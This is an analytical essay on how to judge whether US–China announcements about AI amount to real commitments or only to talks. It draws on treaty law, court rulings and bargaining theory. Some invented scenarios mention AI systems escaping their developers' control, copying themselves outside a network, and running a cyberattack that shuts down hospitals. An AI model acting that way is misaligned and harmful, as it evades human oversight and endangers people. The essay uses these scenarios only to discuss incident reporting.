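# Telling Real AI Safety Commitments Between Rival Governments from Agreements to Keep Talking

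## What governments announce about AI, and four questions to ask of it

A government makes an international commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) when it states that it will do, or refrain from doing, something identifiable. It might commit to warning a rival when an AI system causes serious damage, or to keeping software out of a particular military decision. The United States and China now announce AI outcomes several times a year, but few fit this definition. Most are shared principles, scheduled meetings or channels that officials have yet to build. An outcome amounts to talks about talks if the parties agree only to meet, continue a dialogue or discuss setting something up. Lawyers, bargaining theorists, arms-control analysts, diplomats and forecasters all have ways of telling a commitment from talks about talks, and they sometimes disagree.

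The meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026 illustrates the difficulty, because a newspaper could fairly have reported its outcome either as a limit on military AI or as a remark on television. They met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. In the Chinese account, which Global Times relayed in *Xi meets Trump, calling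 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no reference to military use. More than a week later neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### The form of an outcome, and what it shows about consent

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. Both sides accept the same text, and each usually then puts it through a domestic approval process. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A treaty gives better evidence than any other form that a government, and not only its leader, has agreed. None of the US–China AI outcomes since 2023 is a treaty.

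Two governments can also sign a memorandum, a form they often choose because they do not want to be legally bound. The signatures show that both sides accept the text, but the text may not settle anything. On the same Asian trip, Trump signed a trade agreement with Thailand while negotiators were still finalizing the details; the document marked only a "substantial conclusion" of the negotiations, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

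Governments negotiate a joint statement line by line and publish it as a single text, usually without signing it. Like most memoranda, it typically carries political commitments, which governments expect each other to honour but which create no duty under international law. China, Russia and the United States issued a joint statement in Shenzhen on the day of the Trump–Xi meeting. In it the leaders repeated the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one, and they promised to talk about lowering nuclear risks, as Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). So China and the United States could agree on a joint text that week when they chose to. The declaration also shows that a joint statement can be little more than an agreement to keep talking. KJZZ described the result of the three-way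 meeting as an agreement to continue discussing nuclear risks.

More often each government publishes its own version. A readout is one government's account of a meeting, not agreed word for word with the other side. A fact sheet is a government's list of results, written largely for its own public, and it often includes claims about what *both* leaders agreed. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), while the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). When no common text exists, comparing the two accounts is the closest available test of what both sides accepted. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". In November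 Xi used the same phrase for the relationship but gave its basis as "respect, fairness and reciprocity", as The Straits Times quoted him in *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). The phrase for the relationship is so unusual that the two sides very probably agreed on it. So far only Beijing has included "respect", so that word may not have been agreed. The same caution applies to the White House's statement in September 2026 that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term, which CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

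An official's remark ranks lowest. Bessent's comments on CNBC are one example. Another is Trump's statement to reporters the same day that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. A remark is evidence of what the speaker wants an audience to believe, and officials who have just left a summit tend to overstate what was agreed. The remark may still be accurate, since leaders do reach oral understandings and the other government's silence is not a denial. But an outsider who has only the remark knows that one side consents and has to guess whether the other does.

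### What an outcome contains

The table ranks the contents of announcements, separately from their form, by how much a government must do or give up to keep its word, from least to most. All the examples are invented.

| Content | Invented example | What keeping it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principle | AI should serve humanity and remain under human control. | Nothing that an outsider could point to |
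| Scheduled meeting | Officials of both governments will meet in Geneva in March to discuss the risks of AI. | Sending a delegation |
| Mechanism to be created | The two governments will set up a telephone line for AI emergencies. | Staff, a protocol and an agreed idea of what an emergency is |
| Exchange of information | Each government will tell the other within 24 hours when an AI system on its territory escapes its developer's control. | Disclosing facts that may be embarrassing, or useful to a rival |
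| Joint evaluation | Engineers from both countries will together test each country's most capable model before its release. | Letting a rival's experts near a valuable system |
| Restriction on use or development | Neither government will connect an AI system to the controls of its nuclear weapons. | Giving up a capability, or the option of having it |

Much of what Washington and Beijing announced in the autumn of 2026 belongs in the upper half. Xi's call for human control is a principle. Bessent announced a scheduled meeting in September, when he said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to establish a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. That channel was at that point a mechanism to be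 created, as was the "action plan" for the wider relationship that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to write.

On 10 November, Bessent also said that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an expectation rather than a commitment, and a government gives up far less by sharing general advice about testing than by reporting its own accidents. The military understanding, as Bessent described it, is a restriction. It combines the most demanding kind of content with the weakest form, which is why people could interpret it so differently.

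The order of the table is only a default, because countries give up nothing by accepting a restriction on something neither wanted to do, and a mechanism can start working after it is announced. Trump and Xi's May summit led to a US–China Board of Trade, which held its inaugural meeting by video six months later, on 13 November, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The same article described the scope and operation of the AI incident mechanism as still unclear two months after the Washington summit, which is too soon to judge whether it has succeeded or failed. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' earlier agreements turned into working arrangements.

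### The four tests

Four questions do most of the sorting: whether an outcome is new, agreed by both sides, specific and verifiable.

An outcome is *new* if it goes beyond the baseline, which is what a government had already promised before the announcement or would have done without it. Earlier promises are on record, but analysts have to judge what the government would have done anyway, and they can disagree about that in good faith. For military AI, the record goes back at least to November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz pointed out this precedent in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

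An outcome is *agreed* if both governments have accepted the same undertaking, either in one text or in separate accounts that match on that point. Statements from both governments about the same meeting are not enough on their own.

An announcement is *specific* if a reader can tell who will do what, and by when. Vague wording lets two governments behave differently while each claims to comply. Centrum.cz raised this problem with Bessent's remark, asking whether it would be enough for a person to approve an operation as a whole or whether a commander must confirm each strike.

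And it is *verifiable* if one party can find out whether the other is keeping its promise. Some promises can be checked without on-site inspectors, just by looking or by making a phone call to see who answers.

A statement can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose both presidents sign this invented sentence: "From 1 March 2027, neither government will let an AI system launch a missile unless an officer has approved that launch." It is agreed, and it is specific because it has named parties, a date and an act. It is hardly verifiable, because a missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a program launched it. Whether it is new depends on the rules the two armed forces already follow. If both already require an officer's approval, signing doesn't change how either launches missiles, although it might make the rule more awkward to drop later.

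A promise to meet in Geneva on 3 March is specific and very easy to check, and it is also new if the two sides had no meeting planned. It can pass all four tests without limiting anyone's AI. Readers who apply only the tests will therefore overrate meetings, so the tests work best alongside the ranking of contents. The tests also correct the ranking, which on its own leads readers to overrate restrictions that no one can check.

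### Who needs to know the difference

A rival has to decide what it can safely stop worrying about. If Chinese planners took Bessent's remark as a firm limit on American forces, they would assume that a person had deliberately chosen any large American strike, and they might respond accordingly. That assumption could be disastrous if the limit turned out to be loose. But a government that dismisses a genuine restriction as talk loses the chance to hold the other side to it. Even a government that means well may fail to keep to its own limit. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

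Legislators have to decide whether an international outcome changes the case for a law at home. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and wrote that this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA. An opponent might answer that the president is already arranging guardrails with China, the only serious competitor. That argument is reasonable if the guardrails exist, but if they consist of one sentence at a press briefing, Congress has nothing to defer to and no text to question officials about a year later.

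The difference affects forecasters most directly, because their questions must eventually be resolved yes or no. "Will the United States and China agree to limit military AI before 2027?" resolves as yes if one official's word is enough, but as no if the rule requires a published text from both. Even whether a meeting took place can be hard to establish. UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had fixed their next AI dialogue for 27 November 2026, but three days before that date Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it only as due in November. By December the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relayed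 the South China Morning Post. A question that asked only whether the dialogue would "happen by November" would have needed a rule for what counts as proof.

### US–China summits and official AI talks, November 2023 to November 2026

Chinese ministries published the dates of the Lima and Busan meetings in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) and *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025). Lim and Kok reported the Bessent–He meeting in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

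- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: US and Chinese officials, on AI
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi
- 30 October 2025, Busan: Trump and Xi
- 14 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi
- 20 September 2026, New York: Bessent and He, on AI and trade
- Week of 21 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi
- 27 November 2026: reported date of the next AI dialogue

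## Lawyers ask whether the text creates a duty

An international lawyer reading a summit announcement looks for words by which both governments took on a duty. The text and the circumstances in which the governments adopted it are usually public, so anyone can repeat the exercise, and people who disagree can at least argue over the same sentence. Motives are much harder to check. Outsiders can't establish whether Trump and Xi really want people to make every major military decision, and either leader may want it less next year. The lawyer doesn't have to settle that question, because a government that has accepted a legal duty must fulfill it whatever its leader privately thought, and so must the government that replaces it.

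### What makes a text a treaty

The standard definition of a treaty comes from Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines it as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A treaty can consist of one document or several related ones, and its title doesn't affect its status. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although the State Department accepts many of its rules as customary law.

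In domestic law, American lawyers use "treaty" only for agreements that go to the Senate and call the rest executive agreements, but both kinds bind the country under international law. A memorandum that never went to the Senate can therefore be a treaty under the Vienna Convention. Whether it is one depends mostly on whether the governments intended to bind themselves, a requirement lawyers read into the convention's phrase "governed by international law."

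The State Department has turned this into a checklist for American officials, in section 181.2 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). It has five criteria:

- Intent to be bound. The parties must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, and they must mean the undertaking to have legal force. The department's example of a text that fails is the Helsinki Final Act, the East–West declaration of 1975 on security and human rights, which had only political weight.
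- Significance. Trivial undertakings do not count, even in legal language. Continuing cooperation can count, including the exchange of information, so an AI incident channel would not be too minor.
- Specificity. The language must be precise enough to give an objective measure of performance. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague. The rule has exceptions, because some very general articles of the UN Charter do create obligations, as their drafters intended.
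- Two or more parties. A president who promises money to earthquake victims abroad has made a commitment, perhaps an important one, but not an agreement.
- Form. Missing signatures or final clauses may suggest that the governments did not intend to bind themselves, but an unusual form does not settle the matter.

An undertaking must meet the first four criteria, while form is only evidence. A sentence saying that AI should remain under human control would normally fail on specificity. A promise to report AI incidents within 24 hours would clearly be specific enough, so whether it qualified would depend on intent. In most cases the department's Assistant Legal Adviser for Treaty Affairs decides whether a text qualifies.

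The same regulation requires an agency to put a spoken agreement in writing if it meets the four criteria. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent went on television and described an understanding about military AI. If American officials had meant it to be legally binding, they would have had to write it down and report it to Congress. Nobody published a text in the following week, which suggests that they regarded it as political. The evidence is weak, though, because the paperwork takes time and some of it can stay secret.

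### What Congress gets to see

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 so that it would learn of binding agreements that presidents made without the Senate. The act did not cover non-binding texts. Agencies made many of these, on subjects from antitrust enforcement to nuclear proliferation, and according to Just Security, even the State Department was unaware of some of them.

A December 2022 amendment, in force since September 2023, closed part of this gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, the Secretary of State must now also send Congress the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument", with a detailed description of the legal authority behind it. Congressional leaders receive lists of finalised instruments at least once a month, according to a summary in the Congressional Record (2022), and the State Department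 must publish much of what it sends.

A non-binding text can qualify either because officials reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy or because the chair or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. To judge significance, officials consider whether the text addresses a new policy or only continues existing cooperation, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public has taken an interest. American officials must therefore apply something close to the test of newness, even to texts without legal force.

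Two exclusions could keep an AI instrument off the State Department's lists. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts any non-binding instrument that rests on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, even if a committee chair requests it by letter. A written but non-binding US–China rule on who approves a missile launch could easily fall under this exemption. In most cases, officials also will not submit a document that records the general outcomes of a meeting between senior officials if a government publishes it within 30 days. Most summit fact sheets fit that description. An outsider who finds no AI instrument with China on the lists has therefore learned little. Finding one would mean that there was a finished text, and that either officials thought it significant or a committee had asked for it.

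### How judges have read communiqués, minutes and offers to talk

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has decided several times whether a diplomatic text created a duty. In the Aegean Sea case, the text was a press communiqué. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and announced afterwards that they had decided the Court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf. Neither prime minister signed or initialled the communiqué. Greece then went to the Court alone and argued that Turkey had already consented in Brussels.

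In its 1978 judgment the Court accepted that a joint communiqué could be an international agreement, because no legal rule prevents it. Whether this one was depended on its wording and the circumstances in which the two leaders had drawn it up. Turkey had consistently spoken of the two governments submitting the dispute to the Court together, after negotiating the terms. Although the communiqué said the prime ministers had "decided", the judges concluded that they had made no immediate, unconditional commitment to let either country start a case on its own.

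Bahrain lost a similar argument in 1994. Its foreign minister had signed minutes in Doha on 25 December 1990 with his counterparts from Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Under the minutes, Saudi Arabia would keep mediating between Bahrain and Qatar until May 1991, after which their dispute over islands and seabed could go to the Court. Qatar filed a case that July. The Bahraini minister told the judges that he had meant only to record a political understanding, and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to bind the country on territory by his signature alone.

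The judges found that the minutes did more than summarise a discussion, because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted. They did not think it necessary to ask what the ministers had intended, since a minister who had signed such a text could not later say that he had meant something less. As the ruling shows, lawyers infer intent from the words and the setting, so a signatory's private reservations carry little weight. If American and Chinese officials signed minutes of an AI dialogue that set out what each would report and when, the minutes could bind both countries even under a heading as mild as "summary of discussions".

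Many US–China outcomes consist of a stated willingness to talk. The closest precedent for these is Bolivia v. Chile (2018). Chile occupied Bolivia's Pacific coast, more than 400 kilometres long, during a war that began in 1879, and Bolivia recognised it as Chilean "absolutely and in perpetuity" in a 1904 peace treaty. Over the following century Chile said repeatedly that it was open to discussing Bolivia's access to the sea. In 1950 the two governments exchanged notes about negotiations. In 1975 their presidents signed a declaration at Charaña promising to continue a dialogue, and in 2006 the governments put the "maritime issue" on a 13-point agenda. Bolivia asked the Court to rule that all this had created a duty to negotiate.

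The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that Chile had not taken on a legal duty to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the Pacific Ocean. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018), a duty to negotiate needs the same proof as any other legal duty. The terms, the subject and the conditions of the talks must show that the parties intended to bind themselves. States negotiate all the time, and discussing an issue does not oblige them to continue. The two notes that Bolivia and Chile exchanged in 1950 differed in wording and did not take the same position on the central issue. The Charaña declaration, which emphasized fraternity and solidarity, used the language of a political document.

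Bolivia also relied on estoppel, the rule that stops a state from going back on a position if another state has relied on it and suffered as a result. The judges found that Bolivia had not relied on Chile's statements to its detriment. The headnote of the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018) makes clear that the episodes did not create a duty when taken together, either. Willingness to negotiate becomes a duty when the parties' words and conduct show that they accept one, so a government can repeat the same offer for decades without becoming bound. By this reasoning, a long series of US–China AI dialogues would not by itself oblige either government to hold another.

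Governments can make talking a legal duty. Each must then negotiate in good faith, take reasonable account of the other's interests and be prepared to consider changing its position. They do not have to reach an agreement unless the text also requires a particular result. The International Court of Justice considers that Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does this for disarmament. An agreement to keep talking can therefore be legally binding without changing any AI system.

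The same case also weakens the claim that anyone can tell from a text whether it creates a duty. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* concludes that the 1975 declaration and a later one of 1977 formed a treaty, and that a Chilean memorandum from the early 1960s and Bolivia's reply did too. Oscar Schachter noted in *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977) that lawyers had also drawn opposite conclusions about whether the wartime agreements of Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam were binding. The ambiguity in those agreements was probably deliberate. Legal reading therefore does not produce certainty, but Robinson and the majority disagreed about identifiable documents and published their reasons, so a third person can check who has the better case. That is rarely possible in disputes about what a leader sincerely wanted.

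### Legal force is one scale among several

A yes-or-no answer on legal force leaves out much of what people want to know about a promise. "The Concept of Legalization" (Abbott et al., 2000) rates international arrangements on three scales that can vary independently. *Obligation* is how firmly the parties are bound, from an explicit denial of legal force to an unconditional legal duty. *Precision* is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require, allow or forbid. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties give to outsiders to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. It ranges from the parties simply bargaining with each other to a court issuing binding rulings.

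Kal Raustiala drew different distinctions in "Form and Substance in International Agreements" (2005). He separated an agreement's legal form (binding contract or non-binding pledge) from its substance and from the arrangements for reviewing performance. Substance here means depth, or how far a promise makes a government depart from what it would have done otherwise. He argued that governments trade these features against one another. They may accept a binding contract because its demands are shallow or because nobody will check on them, so legal form alone is a poor guide to how much a government has given up.

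Two invented clauses show how far the scales can diverge. Clause A is in a ratified treaty: "Each Party shall ensure that artificial intelligence remains under meaningful human control." Clause B is in a joint statement: "From 1 March 2027, each side intends to notify the other within 24 hours if an AI system copies itself outside its developer's network. Three engineers from other countries will decide disputed cases. This statement creates no legal obligations."

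| Scale | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High: a treaty, with "shall" | Low: both sides deny legal force |
| Precision | Low: "meaningful" could cover almost anything | High: a date, an event and a deadline |
| Delegation | None: each government interprets the clause for itself | Moderate: outsiders decide disputed cases, without legal force |
| Depth | Shallow, if both governments already claim to keep humans in control | Probably deep: few governments volunteer such news to a rival |
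| Review | None | Partial: the engineers can examine a dispute but would not learn of an incident that both sides missed or one side hid |

A lawyer who asked only about legal force would pick Clause A. Most people worried about runaway AI systems would prefer Clause B, even though a government could abandon it without breaking international law. Whether legal force makes governments more likely to keep their word is a separate empirical question.

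The scales partly match the four tests. Precision is nearly the same as being specific, and delegation and review help with verification but don't guarantee it. A high rating for obligation normally requires an agreed text. But the three scales from Abbott and his co-authors don't show whether a promise is new, because two governments can write an existing practice into a precise, binding treaty with a court attached. Raustiala's depth does cover newness, but measuring it requires guessing what a government would have done without the agreement, which the text doesn't show.

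### The International Law Commission's work in 2026

Foreign ministries have been asking for help with non-binding texts for some time. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020) sets out guidelines for the Organization of American States, which legal advisers from several member governments requested in 2016. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, took up the subject in 2023 and appointed Mathias Forteau, a French law professor, to lead the study. Forteau had already dealt with the problem as one of Bolivia's advocates against Chile.

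At its 2026 session, the International Law Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, with commentaries, on written agreements that create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law (*Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*). Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended. If they did not state their intent, a reader can infer it case by case from the agreement's other features, taken as a whole. The chair of the drafting committee reported that Forteau wanted the project to cover documents that contain commitments rather than every political agreement (Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). That distinction is close to the one between a political commitment and an agreement to keep talking.

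The members' most useful argument was over the express disclaimer, a sentence declaring that a text is not legally binding. Forteau (2025) proposed in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* that a disclaimer should be sufficient to settle the question. The Commission weakened this to "normally sufficient". Some members feared that governments would otherwise add a disclaimer to a text that read like a treaty in every other respect, such as one with a clause on settling disputes. Santalova (2026), who assisted the Russian member, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that members also disagreed over whether a disclaimer creates a presumption. They did caution against inferring that a text without a disclaimer must be binding.

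Governments sometimes mix binding and non-binding provisions in one document. Santalova mentions the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, an agreement against piracy that its participants declared non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance. An AI statement could do the same, for instance by making it a legal duty to answer a call on the incident channel and leaving the rest political. Forteau holds that a binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty, but has promised to address such exceptional cases in the commentary.

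The Commission has not yet written the part that would help most with US–China communiqués, a list of indicators that point towards or away from legal force when a text has no disclaimer. It has left that list for 2027, and its next session opens on 26 April. A committee of the General Assembly began debating the draft on 26 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Even the finished conclusions will not bind governments. The project covers written agreements, so a remark like Bessent's falls outside it, although Fife said the commentary might mention oral agreements by analogy.

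### Why governments avoid treaties, and how lawyers answer

Charles Lipson made the main case against relying on legal form in "Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?" (1991). He argued that governments often choose informal texts for reasons that have little to do with whether they mean to keep their word. They may need an agreement quickly, or expect to change it as circumstances change. They may also want to avoid a long public fight over ratification, or to hide the terms from domestic opponents and allies. All of these reasons apply to AI. Developers release new models every few months, a two-thirds vote in the US Senate is hard to win for anything involving China, and neither the US nor the Chinese military wants to publish how it uses AI.

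A government can make a specific promise and keep it without a written agreement, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The promise mattered a great deal to Moscow, but the Americans refused to exchange letters about it. They had removed the missiles by the following April.

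Lawyers can answer that avoiding a treaty is itself informative. Lipson agreed that states use treaties to stake their reputation on a promise, so that breaking it does them more damage. A government that declines to do this can back out with less damage, and its rival would be unwise to ignore that, however good the reason for informality. The wording of non-binding texts also deserves attention. Negotiators fight over verbs such as "shall" and "intend", and later researchers have built coding systems on them. A political text can also matter legally, because it can help show how the governments behind it understand a treaty they already have.

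The lawyers' method cannot detect a private assurance like Robert Kennedy's. An outsider who relied on it in 1962 would have wrongly concluded that the United States had promised nothing about Turkey. But outsiders who believe in secret assurances on an official's word will often see a promise where there is none, and they will have no text to check.

The objection weakens the question of legal force more than the rest of the lawyers' method. Washington and Beijing have made no AI treaty, so asking whether an outcome is binding doesn't distinguish an incident channel from a vague remark about guardrails. Lawyers can still distinguish them by asking whether both sides accepted the same words and whether those words identify an act and a date. But they can't tell from either answer whether a government would have done the same thing anyway.

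## Bargaining theorists ask whether the promise changes conduct

Bargaining theorists study how rivals make deals that no court will enforce. In their view, a promise has substance only if it makes a government act differently than it otherwise would, whatever its legal form, so a spoken assurance that leads an army to change its procedures counts for more than a ratified treaty that changes nothing. They also ask why a rival should believe a promise before there is any conduct to observe.

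### Why a good record of compliance can mislead

Governments keep most of their promises to each other, and by the early 1990s some lawyers and political scientists had concluded that international rules need little enforcement. They thought governments usually break rules because they misread an ambiguous text, lack the means to comply or face changes they cannot control, so help and openness do more good than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but disputed that this made enforcement unimportant. Governments choose which promises to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they avoid promising anything difficult.

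They compared this to a school-board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't considered that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

A treaty's depth is the difference between what a government promises and what it would have done without the treaty. Suppose that two governments agree to report serious AI incidents to each other (the figures are invented). The first already reports 80% of its incidents and promises 85%. The second reports 10% and promises 60%. If their reporting rates would otherwise have stayed the same, the first promise has a depth of 5 percentage points and the second a depth of 50. A year later, the first government reports 85% and the second 50%. Someone who scores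 only compliance will give the first government full marks and record that the second broke its promise, even though the second promise produced 40 extra reports per 100 incidents and the first produced 5.

Depth should be measured from what a government would have done without the promise, which is not always today's figure. If a new domestic law was going to push the second government to 55% anyway, its promise has a depth of only 5 points. If the first government was about to cut its reporting to 30%, its modest-looking promise has a depth of 55 points.

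Downs and colleagues found many shallow promises in well-known treaties. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of intercontinental missile launchers. The Americans were not building any, and the Soviets could finish those they had started. A later agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments promised to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts came before ratification.

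Deeper promises need more enforcement, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Downs and colleagues gave the example of two countries that each charge 100% tariffs when they do not cooperate. If both promise to cut tariffs by 5%, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two rounds. Larger cuts require longer suspensions, and even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. But if Washington and Beijing announced a demanding limit on AI with no penalty for breaking it, a bargaining theorist would suspect either that the limit was shallower than it looked or that someone would break it.

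This reasoning applies only where each side could gain by cheating. Two governments that want to reach each other in an emergency both benefit from using the same telephone protocol, and neither gains by secretly using a different one. An agreement on the protocol can change what both do without enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument would fail if temptations to cheat were much rarer than game theorists assume.

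### When words alone carry information

A government knows more than its rival about its own intentions and accidents. Whether it can convey that knowledge just by talking depends on what it wants the rival to believe. Economists call talk cheap if it affects anyone's payoff only through how the listener responds, so that a lie carries no penalty in itself.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, gave the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people prefer the easy one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. In intermediate cases, she would like to seem slightly better than she is. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*,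 showed that a speaker in this position can still indicate a range in which the truth lies. A vague statement from a rival can therefore be believable where a precise one would not be.

A listener can always justify ignoring cheap talk. If the employer ignores what the applicant says, she has no reason to tell the truth, so the employer is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin considered this outcome absurd when the two sides' interests agree. In practice, they wrote, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Readers of a summit fact sheet can ask the same question.

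When an insincere government would also want to be believed, a promise must be costly to be credible. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make it so. They can tie their hands by ensuring that breaking their word will hurt them later, for example because voters will punish them. Or they can sink costs by taking them on at the start, as when they mobilise troops. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied both ideas to AI. A government ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing AI models, and it sinks costs when it introduces licensing or registration requirements for algorithms.

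There is some evidence that politicians respond to such signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in which both kinds of signal affected how resolute they judged a country to be. But resolve is about standing firm, while most AI commitments require a rival to believe in restraint.

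In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined an extreme case of this: whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They saw two main difficulties. An aggressive government could act restrained until it had an overwhelming advantage, because the eventual gain might exceed any ordinary penalty for breaking its word. Intentions can also change, because new officials take over or power changes the people who hold it. They doubted that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. They were more hopeful about cases where adversaries are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, since a little reassurance may then be enough.

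By this reasoning, Bessent's remark about military AI constrains the United States only slightly. Opponents could quote it against the administration, but he gave them no written text to cite, and few voters are likely to care whether the administration kept a promise to Beijing.

### An accident message, worked through

Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down hospitals in one country and investigators trace it to another. The second country's government tells the first that the attack was an accident and that an AI agent had escaped its developer's control. The first government has to decide whether to retaliate.

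The numbers in this example are invented. Before the message arrives, the receiver thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. It will hold back from retaliating only if it thinks the chance of an accident is above 70%. If the sender is believed and so avoids retaliation, it gains 100 points, whether it is honest or lying.

The sender gives up nothing by sending the message, so both an honest sender and a deceiver would send it. In 100 crises of this kind, 50 begin with an accident and 50 with an order, and the receiver gets the same message every time. The receiver therefore still thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate, so it retaliates. If it trusted the message, every deceiver would escape punishment by sending it. Like the applicant who wants the better job whatever her ability, the sender wants to avoid retaliation whether or not the attack was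 an accident.

Now suppose the sender can also open its logs, the records of what the AI agent did and who instructed it, to the receiver's investigators. An honest sender loses something by doing this, say 30, because the logs reveal how its systems work and how badly its developer managed them. A deceiver would lose more, say 150. Its real logs contain the order to attack, so it would have to forge a set good enough to pass inspection and risk exposing the whole operation.

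| | Honest sender | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being believed | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of opening logs | 30 | 150 |
| Net result of opening logs | +70 | −50 |

The honest sender opens its logs and the deceiver does not, so the receiver can tell them apart. This works whenever:

honest sender's cost < benefit of being believed < deceiver's cost

Expense alone does not make a signal informative. If opening logs cost everyone 30, both kinds of sender would do it, and if it cost everyone 150, neither would, so the receiver would learn nothing in either case.

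The method can also fail if the stakes rise. If the receiver is threatening a missile strike, being believed might be worth 500 to a deceiver, who would then accept a loss of 150 to achieve it. Opening logs might therefore settle a minor incident but not a grave one, where the receiver most needs to know the truth.

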